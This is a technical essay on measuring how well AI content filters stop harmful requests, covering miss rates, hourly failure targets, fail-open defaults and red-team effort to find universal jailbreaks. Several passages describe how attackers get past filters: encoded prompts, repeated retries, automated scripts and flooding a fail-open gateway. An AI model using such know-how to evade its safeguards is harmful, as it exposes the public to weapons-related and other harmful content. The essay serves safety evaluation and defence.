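| Llama-3.1-8B | Hu | about 1,400 items | 7.7% | 84.8% |
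| Llama Guard 3 8B | Hu | about 1,200 items | 34.5% | below 32.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Hu | about 1,200 items | 50.2% | below 32.9% |

PolyGuard, YuFeng-XGuard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are specialised filters. The other three are general-purpose models that Hu instructed to act as filters. Hu left one benchmark, about moral judgements, out of the comparison of specialised filters. These filters' false alarm rates were all below 32.9%, the average for the general-purpose models.

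All these rates are much worse than the invented filter's 1% and 0.1%. On the invented service, PolyGuard-8B's rates would mean about 10 misses and 911,000 false alarms a day, so roughly one block in 10,000 would be correct. However, the test sets are probably harder than ordinary traffic. Wu and colleagues took their harmful prompts from a collection that applies ten attack methods, and Hu included harmless prompts designed to provoke false alarms.

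The comparisons also disagree. In Hu's test, ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, but Wu and colleagues found that the ShieldGemma models had far higher false alarm rates than miss rates on every kind of text. Differences in policy explain part of the disagreement. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and Hu found that the model missed most of the harmful items in a benchmark with a much broader list. Many of those items may not count as misses under ShieldGemma's own policy.

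The oracle in Wu and colleagues' test also calls for some caution. Three large language models labelled the texts by majority vote, and people intervened only when none of the models could support the majority's label with a quotation from the text. If a filter judged a borderline prompt better than the three models did, the test would count its judgment as an error.

Another benchmark shows that when harm is rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. Gemma3 flagged 28.1% of the same posts when the policy came with prototypical examples and 55.1% when it came with contextual ones. Even if gemma3 caught every post that the annotators flagged, at most 4.4% of its flags with contextual examples were correct. Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% of the posts throughout, so a low flagging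 rate is achievable.

### When the mix of harmful requests is unknown

A miss rate applies to a particular mix of harmful requests, and critics can object that no operator knows that mix. The filter's own records are little help, because they identify only the harmful requests it caught. An estimate of the mix based on them would overrepresent blunt requests and so understate the miss rate.

One reply is to publish a separate miss rate for each kind of request and let each operator apply their own weights. A filter's performance can vary greatly between kinds. When Wu and colleagues looked only at prompts in a cipher or a similar encoding, PolyGuard-8B's F1 score on the models' answers, which combines precision with the share of harmful texts caught, fell from 84.15% to 29.89%. An operator whose users rarely send encoded prompts might reasonably worry less about this drop than one whose users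 send them every day.

Zhao responds by replacing the single profile with a range of plausible ones. In the invented table, if coded requests make up between 1% and 10% of harmful requests, and only the share of blunt requests changes to compensate, the miss rate is between 1% and 4.3%. Even without any assumption about the mix, the miss rate is at most 37%, the rate for the kind of request in the table that the filter misses most often.

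Testers can send the difficult kinds of request more often than they naturally occur and then weight the results by the profile. Zhao adds that weighting cannot make up for kinds of request that nobody tested.

These replies deal well with unknown proportions, less well with new kinds of request, and least well with attackers who change their requests in response to the filter. Zhao recommends a separate security argument for such attackers. The objection also applies to other measures of harm in use, because misses per request and misses per hour depend on the same unknown mix.

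### When the question is how much harm gets through

To work out how many harmful requests a service lets through, the public needs to know how many it receives as well as its filter's miss rate. At a miss rate of 1%, a service that received 100 harmful requests a day would let through one of them, but it would let through 1,000 a day if it received 100,000.

Supporters of the per-demand figure can reply that this separation is useful. The supplier can measure the miss rate before the filter goes into service but has no control over who will use the filter. The operator can then estimate the number of missed requests per day by multiplying the miss rate by an estimate of daily harmful requests. If traffic changes, the operator can repeat the calculation without testing the filter again.

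The product would still count misses rather than actual harm, since a model may refuse a harmful request that the filter has passed. When Lin and colleagues ran an agent without a filter on 48 unsafe tasks, it handled nine (18.75%) safely. Misses also differ in severity, and one set of instructions for a weapon may matter more than a thousand insults. Zhao addresses this by estimating a separate failure probability for each severity level.

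A miss rate alone does not measure the public's exposure to harm. But if a supplier published only the number of misses per day, customers could not tell whether a low number came from a good filter or from a lack of harmful requests.

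## The case for a dangerous failure rate per hour

The miss rate doesn't account for how many harmful requests a service receives. The argument for an hourly rate is that harm to the public depends on the total number of misses, so engineers should limit that total. Functional safety already does this for protective devices that are called on frequently, by limiting their average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

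### From a miss rate to misses per hour

If *N* harmful requests arrive in *T* hours and the filter misses each with probability *m*, it misses *N* × *m* of them on average. Dividing by *T* gives

misses per hour = (N / T) × m = d × m

where *d* is the demand rate, the number of harmful requests per hour. This is IEC's formula for low demand mode, hazard rate = demand rate × PFDavg, with the miss rate in place of PFDavg.

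With this substitution, the formula holds for a filter at any demand rate, provided that *m* is averaged over the requests that actually arrive. For a valve, it holds only while demands are rare. Engineers repair a seized valve after it fails on the first demand, so multiplying by a high demand rate would count accidents that the repair prevented. A miss leaves the filter unchanged, so this overcounting does not occur.

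The hypothetical service receives 100 harmful requests a day, or 4.17 an hour. With a miss rate of 1%, its filter misses 0.042 an hour, about 4,200 times the SIL 1 ceiling of 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. To get under that ceiling, the filter would need a miss rate below 0.00001 / 4.17, or 2.4 in a million, which is about one miss every 11 years.

If harmful requests arrive at random and the filter misses each independently, the chance of *t* hours without a miss is e^(−dmt). For one day on this service, the chance is 37%. Real misses probably come in clusters, because someone who finds a wording that works can send it again or share it. A week without a miss is therefore weaker evidence of a good filter than the formula implies.

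### A flare system with two safeguards

Lundteigen and colleagues show what happens to both measures when demands become more frequent. Their example is the flare system mentioned earlier, which sends a process plant's unwanted gas through a drum to a flare to be burned. The drum's outlet normally stays closed. When the pressure gets too high, an automatic system opens a valve, and if that fails, a mechanical device opens at a slightly higher pressure. The hazardous event is the outlet staying closed when it should open, and the tolerable frequency is less than once in 10,000 years.

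With two safeguards, the formula gains a factor:

hazard rate = demand rate × PFDavg of the automatic system × failure probability of the mechanical device

The published figures imply that the mechanical device fails on one demand in 100. The automatic system may therefore fail up to 0.01 times a year, however many demands there are. Dividing that rate by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the PFH column below.

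| Demands per year | Required PFDavg | SIL for that PFDavg | Required PFH, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | SIL 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 0.002 | SIL 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 0.001 | SIL 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 0.0005 | SIL 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

A tenfold rise in demands reduces the maximum allowed PFDavg to a tenth. The PFH limit stays the same and falls within SIL 1, so an engineer who chose PFH would specify a lower grade for the same function than one who chose PFDavg.

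A lower grade does not make the target easier to meet. The automatic system has 4.1 dangerous failures per million hours, nearly four times the PFH limit. More frequent proof tests would not lower its PFH, because the formula for this system does not include the interval between tests. PFH counts every dangerous failure as if it would be discovered through a demand, but at two demands a year, it would often be discovered through a test first.

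For a filter, too, the limit on misses per hour stays fixed as harmful requests increase, so the permitted miss rate shrinks. If the invented service received 1,000 harmful requests a day instead of 100, the SIL 1 ceiling would require a miss rate below 0.24 in a million. But ten times as many harmful requests also produce ten times as many misses an hour, because the filter can misjudge each one, whereas a valve's PFH stays about the same because the valve corrodes at much the same rate however many demands arrive.

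### From misses to injuries

Other fields have strict targets for failures over time. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list several, including a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. They argue that an image classifier's error rate means little without such a target to compare it with.

A classifier that rarely makes an error per image can still exceed an hourly failure target. Suppose a classifier makes one error in 100 million images, and a car's camera takes ten images a second. The car processes 36,000 images an hour, so the classifier would make an error about every 2,800 hours on average, which is 36,000 times as often as the target allows. Goldman and Tsotsos accept, though, that many misclassifications would not be catastrophic and that other parts of the car might catch them.

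For the same reason, the factor of 4,200 is only illustrative. Before a miss injures anyone, the model has to answer the request, the answer has to be correct enough to use, and someone has to act on it. If one miss in 10,000 led to a serious injury, a filter with one miss a day would contribute to such an injury about every 27 years. The real share of misses that lead to serious injury is unknown, and it must be very different for requests about insults and requests about nerve agents.

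Engineers also begin with a hazard analysis, which sets a tolerable frequency for the accident itself, rather than applying the SIL 1 ceiling to a device just because it is the most lenient. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, if a busy safety function is the last line of defence, its PFH limit comes directly from that frequency. If other safeguards come after it, engineers can treat its failures as initiating events and work out how many the later safeguards can handle. For a content filter, these might include the model's own refusal and account monitoring for suspicious behaviour.

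Suppose such an analysis tolerated one serious injury in 100 years, and one miss in 10,000 led to an injury. The filter could then miss 100 harmful requests a year, or 0.011 an hour, which is over a thousand times the SIL 1 ceiling. The invented filter misses 365 a year, so it would still fail, but it would pass with a miss rate of 0.27%. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the tolerable frequency would be far lower. The hourly measure can express either requirement, but someone has to do the analysis first. The weakest input to that analysis is the share of misses that lead to harm.

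### When traffic grows

The main objection to the hourly rate is that it rises with traffic, even if the filter hasn't changed. A supplier could improve its filter by a third and still report more misses an hour than last year. The table compares four measures on the invented service, assuming it has a million users.

| Change (invented figures) | Miss rate | Misses per hour | Misses per million requests | Misses per million users per year |
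|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.042 | 0.1 | 365 |
| Users and all traffic double | 1% | 0.083 | 0.1 | 365 |
| Same users send twice as many harmless requests | 1% | 0.042 | 0.05 | 365 |
| Same users send twice as many harmful requests | 1% | 0.083 | 0.2 | 730 |
| Filter misses twice as large a share | 2% | 0.083 | 0.2 | 730 |

The objection is a good reason not to use misses per hour to choose between two filters. Misses per hour double in three of these cases, but the filter is to blame in only one of them, and only the miss rate shows this. When traffic doubles, though, the harm that gets through also doubles, and a measure of exposure should reflect that.

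The other two rates can stay flat while total misses rise as the service grows, which makes them comfortable for an operator to publish. Misses per user are more informative when the harm falls on users. Someone worried that a service might encourage self-harm wants to know the risk to one user in a year, which does not rise because the service has more users. If the harm falls on outsiders, as with a chemical attack, only the total number of misses matters, however many users the service has.

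Aviation avoids some of this problem by counting flight hours. Goldman and Tsotsos report a target for aircraft of 10⁻⁷ failures per flight hour, so an airline with twice the fleet may have twice as many failures and still meet it. A content filter has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour, so an operator could lower the reported rate without reducing the harmful material that reaches the public. If the invented service runs 100 copies of its classifier on different servers, the operator could count 100 filter-hours for every hour of service, and the rate would drop from 0.042 to 0.00042. The operator could also divide the service into ten smaller ones, each with a tenth of the misses.

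Anyone reporting an hourly figure needs to say what was running during that hour. If the aim is to protect the public, it makes sense to count dangerous failures per clock hour across all copies and services combined.

### What large platforms count

For years, social media companies have tried to measure what gets past their filters, and they mostly publish the result as a share of views. YouTube's Violative View Rate is the percentage of video views that go to videos breaking its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube takes a sample of views, has reviewers judge the videos, and calculates the percentage from their decisions. The rate excludes spam.

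YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views. The NZ Herald reported a rate of 0.63% to 0.72% three years earlier, in the last quarter of 2017. Google also asked an outside expert to review its sampling, and Analysis Group, a consultancy, published the report.

The equivalent for a content filter is misses per request. The operator can estimate this rate directly by sampling exchanges, without knowing how many harmful requests came in or relying on the filter's records of what it caught. Sampling suits YouTube because violations there are fairly common, but on the invented service, reviewers would have to read an average of 10 million exchanges to find one miss.

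A percentage can also make a large number look small. According to NZ Herald, YouTube declined to disclose the total number of views, saying that a percentage puts the problem in the context of the whole platform. But 0.16% of a billion views is 1.6 million views.

These rates also change when the rules change or when reviewers label samples differently. A stricter policy on online gambling in early 2025 slightly increased the Violative View Rate, according to YouTube. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) give the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram as 0.09% to 0.11%, up from 0.06% to 0.07%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which affected how they labelled the samples. A drop in violent and graphic content on Facebook, from about 0.2% to 0.15% or 0.16%, is more likely to be real, since Meta attributes it to adjustments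 in its detection technology.

Meta uses the same kind of denominator for its false alarms. It reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in a quarter. It calls this "enforcement precision", although precision usually means the share of removals that were correct. An error rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items.

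Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, which should make larger samples practical. An operator who does the same with a content filter risks publishing a rate that is too low, because a model with the same blind spots as the filter will overlook the items that the filter let through.

### Time without a filter

So far, the hourly rate has been the miss rate multiplied by traffic. The case for an hourly rate is stronger when failures build up with time, as they do when the filter is not running and the service fails open, letting requests through unchecked.

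A better filter than the invented one might have a miss rate of 0.1% and be down 0.1% of the time, or 43 minutes in 30 days. The earlier formula for outages, u + (1 − u) × p, then gives 0.2%, so the downtime doubles the number of harmful requests that get through. The invented service receives 3,000 harmful requests in 30 days. This filter would misjudge three of them, and about three more would arrive while it was down.

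Outages matter more as classifiers improve. A filter that met the SIL 1 ceiling on this service could let through only 2.4 of every million harmful requests, and an outage of about six seconds a month would use up that allowance.

The hourly figure is also ambiguous when a filter has outages. PFH counts failures, so one 43-minute outage a month is one dangerous failure in 720 hours, or 0.0014 an hour. Ten outages of 4.3 minutes each would give ten times that PFH but let through the same number of harmful requests. A valve's failure count tends to match its accident count, because one failure normally causes at most one accident before someone repairs the valve. Reports on filters should instead count the harmful requests that got through, or give both the length and frequency of outages.

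### Fail open or fail closed

Several large vendors let requests through when their filters fail. Microsoft does so on Azure, as described earlier, and an older edition of its documentation contains the same warning. Google customers can connect a filter called Model Armor to Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the check if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or is unavailable in the region. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses.

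OpenAI offers software, also called Guardrails, that developers can add to their applications. If a check cannot run, the software by default reports that it found no violation and carries on, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode". In functional safety, a fail-safe device goes to its safe state when it breaks, so an engineer who relied on the name would expect the opposite. Developers can switch to a stricter mode that raises an error.

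OpenAI's example of such a failure is an invalid model name in the settings. A misspelt name could leave the check off until someone notices, so it is worse in one respect than an outage, which ends when someone restores the service. Google's Model Armor carries a similar risk. When a customer turns it on for a whole project with the standard command, it inspects text without blocking it until the customer separately selects blocking. Once the customer has selected blocking, Google does report some configuration errors, such as missing permissions.

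Other companies chose the opposite default. MuleSoft sells software that connects applications and can send their requests to Amazon's filter. The software rejects a request if the filter does not respond within a time limit, normally five seconds, unless the customer turns on a fail-open option. Redpanda's Agentic Data Plane also rejects a request when it cannot complete the check. API7, which makes a similar gateway, advises customers to turn fail-open off when strict enforcement matters more than availability.

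Heavy traffic can stop the checks even when nothing is broken. AWS's *Quotas* for its European Sovereign Cloud lists a default limit of 1,500 filter checks a minute for each account in each region, and AWS may refuse sudden bursts even below that. The invented service averages nearly 7,000 requests a minute. If such a service failed open at the limit, an attacker could flood it with harmless requests and slip in a harmful one. The outage formula would then underestimate the risk, because it assumes that harmful requests arrive no more often during outages than at other times.

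Anthropic has disclosed a failure of this general kind. The classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day.

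At the invented service's share of 1 in 100,000, about 1,300 of those exchanges would have been harmful, but people working on feedback for a model may send very different requests from those the public sends. Whatever the number, the miss rate on that traffic was 100%, and a laboratory test of the classifiers during those eleven months would have found nothing wrong with them. Running the frequent automated test suggested earlier on each route into the model would probably have exposed the gap on the first day.

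Failing closed turns an outage of the filter into an outage of the whole service, so it is not always the better choice. During a 43-minute outage, the invented service would refuse 300,000 requests to stop three harmful ones. That is 100,000 refusals for each miss prevented, compared with about 101 false alarms in normal running. This is absurd for mild insults, but many people would accept it for nerve agents. An operator could fail closed for that function alone if its software can still identify the relevant requests. A second, simpler filter that takes over when the first one fails would avoid part of the dilemma.

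### Two filters in a row

Many operators use more than one filter anyway. If two filters check every request and either can block it, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it:

misses per hour = d × m₁ × c

Here *m₁* is the first filter's miss rate, and *c* is the share of its misses that the second filter also misses. The formula does not apply to Anthropic's two-stage system, because its larger classifier does not check every exchange.

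*c* equals the second filter's own miss rate only if the two filters fail independently, and they almost certainly do not, because some requests are harder than others. If their failures were independent, two filters that each miss 1% would together miss 0.01%, and the invented service would let through one harmful request in 100 days.

The invented mix of requests from the previous section shows how much this matters. Suppose that both filters have the miss rates given there, and that within each kind of request they really are independent:

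| Kind of harmful request (invented figures) | Share of harmful requests | Share that each filter misses | Share that both miss | Contribution to joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 90% | 0.2% | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| Disguised as fiction | 9% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0225% |
| Written in a code | 1% | 37% | 13.7% | 0.137% |
| All | 100% | 1.00% | | 0.16% |

The joint miss rate is 16 times the product of the two filters' separate miss rates. The second filter cuts misses by a factor of about six instead of 100, and one harmful request gets through roughly every six days. Coded requests are 1% of the total but 86% of those that both filters miss. A second filter with the same weakness as the first adds little protection against anyone who has found it.

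The result is even worse if the filters also share a cause of failure, such as training on the same examples or a supplier building both on the same language model. In the extreme case, they miss exactly the same requests, *c* is 100%, and the second filter is useless. If each filter has a miss rate of 1%, the joint rate can be anything from zero to 1%, and cannot be narrowed down from the individual rates alone.

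In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) address a related problem for AI agents. They propose three layers of protection, which check the agent's plan, surroundings and physical movements, and they multiply conditional probabilities like *c* to avoid assuming independence. They warn that layers could fail together if they rely on the same language model. Using a different model for each layer helps only partly, since leading models share much of their training data and all the layers process the same plan.

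Their arithmetic does not apply directly to stacked filters. In their design, each layer checks something different and the system is safe only if all three succeed, so for given failure rates it is better if the failures coincide. Two filters that look for the same thing let a request through when they fail together. One of their formulas is also wrong when all three layers share a cause of failure, because it adds the probabilities that pairs of layers fail together to a lower bound on safety. If all three layers always failed together, 10% of the time, the system would be safe 90% of the time, but the formula would give a lower bound of 100%.

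Functional safety engineers call a shared cause of this kind a *common-cause failure*, and they try to design it out. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, suggest using three or more learned components that either work from different kinds of input, or use different models and training data and come from different development teams. They believe the chance of all the components being wrong might then be low enough to disregard, by analogy with a hardware rule in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. Their proposal depends on the components being sufficiently independent.

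Content filters can follow either route. One filter can read the user's prompt and another the model's answer. Because their inputs differ, an encoded request might get past the first filter but produce an answer in plain English that the second detects. If the model answers in the same code, both filters may fail.

Different classifiers do not help if they depend on the same infrastructure. If both run behind one gateway that fails open, all of the gateway's downtime adds to the joint miss rate. In the example, 0.1% of downtime would raise the rate from 0.16% to 0.26%, and adding filters behind the gateway could not bring it below 0.1%. Morikawa and Matsubara also tell designers of independent safety monitors to look for *cascading failures*, in which one component's failure causes another's. A backup filter that takes over all the traffic when the main one fails could exceed its own quota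 within minutes.

Stacking filters also increases false alarms. Two filters that each block 0.1% of harmless requests can together block up to 0.2%, or up to 20,000 requests a day on the invented service. Differences between the filters reduce joint misses, but they also tend to push false alarms closer to that maximum.

Bensalem and colleagues point out that for AI agents, the rates at which layers fail together have to come from data, because nobody can derive them from the design. The numbers in their worked example are only illustrative. In principle, an operator can measure the rate for two content filters by sending the same harmful requests to both and counting the ones that both miss, separately for each kind of request. Good filters will rarely both miss the same request, so the test needs far more requests than a test of either filter alone.

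## The case for measuring an attacker's effort

Miss rates and hourly rates both assume that harmful requests arrive in a fairly stable mix. Attackers choose requests they expect to work, learn from refusals, and reuse whatever gets through, so their requests are not a random sample. A filter with an excellent average can therefore fail almost every time against one person who has found a method that works. Security researchers often prefer to measure how much work it takes to find such a method.

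### Replacing time with effort

The idea is older than language models. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, noted that the official ratings of their day, such as the US Defense Department's Orange Book, graded the safeguards built into a system. A better grade did not tell anyone how well the system would resist an attack. They wanted a measure of how a system behaves in use, like the ones reliability engineers already had, so they looked for an equivalent of each term:

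| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Failure | Breach |
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Conditions of use | Attackers and their behaviour, together with normal use |
| Time | Effort spent by the attacker |
| Time to next failure | Effort to next breach |

Time was the hardest reliability term to match in security. A machine in use is always exposed to its own faults, but even a weak computer system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the attacker's effort, which can include money, elapsed time, skill and experience. It also includes work the operator never sees, such as practising on a different system.

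If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's security is the function

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that it withstands an attack of effort *e*. In the simplest case, every extra hour of work has the same small chance of success, however many hours have gone before. Then R(e) = exp(−λe), where λ is the breach rate per hour of effort.

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that real attacks are so simple. Attackers try their best ideas first, so the chance of success per hour should fall as they run out of ideas. They also learn about the system as they go, which should raise that chance. The two effects might cancel out, but only experiments could settle that. R(e) might also never reach zero, meaning some systems would survive unlimited effort.

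An owner who wants to estimate the risk of a breach in the next year also needs to know how much effort attackers will make in that time. Littlewood and colleagues kept this separate so that a system's rating would not depend on how many people attack it. Effort to breach, like the miss rate, therefore describes the filter rather than the harm to the public.

### What repetition does to a miss rate

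If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter blocks 99% of an attacker's attempts (*p* = 1%), the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Retrying an identical request does not help against an input classifier, so the chance of success stays at 1%. Repetition helps more when the filter checks answers, because a model's wording is usually partly random and the same request can produce a new answer with a lower risk score.

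Repeating an attack also helps it get past the model's own refusals. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes early tests of four models by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute. The models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers tried the same attack patterns five times in a row. If the five attempts were independent, a 90% success rate would mean each one worked about 37% of the time.

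Varied retries can succeed more often or less often than the formula predicts. A hundred rewordings of one bad idea may all fail for the same reason, and so count as only a few independent attempts. But an attacker who notices which kind of request comes closest to working can concentrate on it. In the invented mix used earlier, the filter missed 37% of coded requests, so five independent attempts of that kind would succeed at least once 90% of the time.

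Banning accounts limits the number of attempts an attacker can make from each one. Suppose a service closes an account after three blocked requests. At a miss rate of 1%, each account has about a 3% chance of getting something through, so an attacker would need 34 accounts on average. The ban adds the price of those accounts to the attack, though a determined attacker can still succeed. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 3,000 harmless requests also has a 58% chance of collecting three false alarms and losing their account. Counting only blocks that come close together would spare most of these people, but it would also help attackers who space out their attempts.

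### Anthropic's red-team programmes

A *red team* is a group of people who attack a system to test it. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic asked theirs to find a universal jailbreak, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are no longer independent, because the same method works on all of them.

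Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter that guarded the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. About 183 people actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported methods got the model to answer all ten questions.

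The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for practical use. The updated version, which refused far less, went through an automated test instead. In its announcement of the work, Anthropic (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts succeeded without the filter and 4.4% with it.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a filter of this type for a week in February 2025 by trying to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

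Cunningham and colleagues (2026) later compared four filters, paying up to $35,000 for a successful attack on the more recent ones. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail. The table lists their results after those from 2025.

| Filter | Attacks on a fixed test set that succeeded | Red-team effort | Outcome |
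|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | 0.5% | about 4,720 hours | no universal jailbreak |
| Updated type, 2025 | 4.4% | about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | 1 universal jailbreak |
| Last generation, 2026 | – | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, 4 of which answered every question |
| Single exchange classifier, 2026 | – | 226,000 queries | 2 high-risk vulnerabilities, 1 of which answered every question |
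| Two-stage, 2026 | – | 569,000 queries | 5 high-risk vulnerabilities, none of which answered every question |
| Production version, 2026 | about 1.4% (a similar first stage alone) | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 1 high-risk vulnerability, which did not answer every question |

The test-set rates are a poor guide to how the two filters fared under prolonged attack. The prototype's 0.5% and the updated filter's 4.4% can't be compared directly because they come from different test sets. Without any filter, 14% of the attacks in the first set succeeded, against 86% in the second. Of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, the prototype let through about 3.6% and the updated filter about 5.1%. Nobody could have predicted from those two numbers that thousands of hours of attack would produce no universal jailbreak against the prototype and one against the updated filter.

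The red-team results are also less certain than they look. Cunningham and colleagues rank the filters by vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which fell from 0.0187 for the last generation to 0.005 for the production version. But the production figure is based on only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If the production version were no better than the last generation, attackers would still find one vulnerability or none in that many queries about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the newer filters by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward and giving the attackers sample questions with marking schemes. Most of these changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the true improvement may be larger than the measured one.

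The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic looked for a universal jailbreak, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. The results partly support him. Nine reports on the prototype contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, and in the public test, 339 people got past the first question while only four got past the eighth. "No universal jailbreak" is a useful finding about weapons that take many steps to make, but it could hide a great many misses when a harm needs only one answer. Cunningham and colleagues count attacks that get answers to more than five of eight questions, which only partly fixes this.

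### How long government experts needed

AISI's red team reports the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and over seven hours for the second. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

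UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) described the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement. That is fair for these two systems but not for the industry as a whole. AISI stresses that progress was uneven, with much less of it outside biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a member of AISI's red team said that the latest models from different companies might take from 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak.

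The most recent figure is from May 2026. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request about hacking that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with several steps. The seven hours in the earlier report were for a test on biology, which companies usually defend more heavily than other subjects, so the slightly shorter time here doesn't mean that safeguards got worse.

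FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports tests of four models under identical conditions to find the cost of reliably obtaining help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. A price is easier for a customer to understand than a failure probability, and it can combine the costs of labor and computing.

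### Whose effort counts

Hours are not a standard unit of effort, because attackers differ in skill. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own experts to develop a similar attack. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, which builds on the 1993 proposal, lists what a full measure of effort might need to include: the attacker's education, skill and experience, the resources used, and several kinds of time, such as working hours and computer time. There is no agreed way to combine these into a single measure.

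Automated tools let attackers make more attempts per hour. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using software that automatically sent a chatbot thousands of questions and prompts. Anthropic's latest red team averaged 114 attempts per hour, or one every 32 seconds, so some of its members were probably automating their work too. A filter that withstands 100 hours of manual attempts might last only one hour against a good script. Time-to-defeat figures are therefore likely to go out of date as attackers' tools improve, even if the filter stays the same.

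Pay can also affect an attacker's effort. Anthropic opened its public test without a prize and announced one of up to $20,000 on the third day. The first complete success came on the sixth day. The prize may have attracted better attackers or persuaded existing ones to work harder, or people may have needed that long to learn the system. We can't tell these explanations apart without a record of the hours spent each day. A state or a terrorist group might value success at far more than $20,000.

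Even within one test, the time one attacker takes to find a vulnerability can be far from the average. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production version took 30 of the red team's 1,736 hours to find. The simple formula can produce this pattern even if all attackers are equally skilled. If λ is one breach per 1,736 hours, someone who spends 30 hours has a 1.7% chance of success. Fifty-eight such people would find one vulnerability between them on average, and whoever found it would have spent at most 30 hours. The discovery time covers only the attacker who succeeded, so it understates the effort a typical attacker should expect to need.

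In the same model, only the total effort matters, so 100 people who each spend 30 hours have the same 82% chance of success as one person who spends 3,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues questioned whether this is reasonable. One expert working for months would be more dangerous than a hundred amateurs if the amateurs all tried the same few popular ideas, as they might. But if the amateurs share what they learn, they could be more dangerous than the expert.

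Researchers have had trouble collecting the data to settle such questions. *On measurement of operational security*, by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, describes a pilot experiment to test whether collecting such data was feasible. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a French laboratory, planned to analyse data on attacks against computers but did not expect to obtain plausible attack rates or effort distributions. AI companies have since made progress on part of this problem because they can log every attempt and pay the attackers to report their hours.

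### When the search finds nothing

When a red team fails to break a filter, it shows only that people with its skills, tools and pay would need more effort than it spent. In the simple model, a filter that is broken once per 1,575 hours of attack on average would still survive 4,720 hours about 5% of the time. The prototype could therefore be considerably weaker than "4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak" suggests.

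Stopping a test early can be misleading. If Anthropic had ended the public test after five days, it could have reported that hundreds of people had failed to get answers to all the questions. Two days later, four had succeeded. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in the paid programme found an attack on the two-stage filter that got every question answered, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

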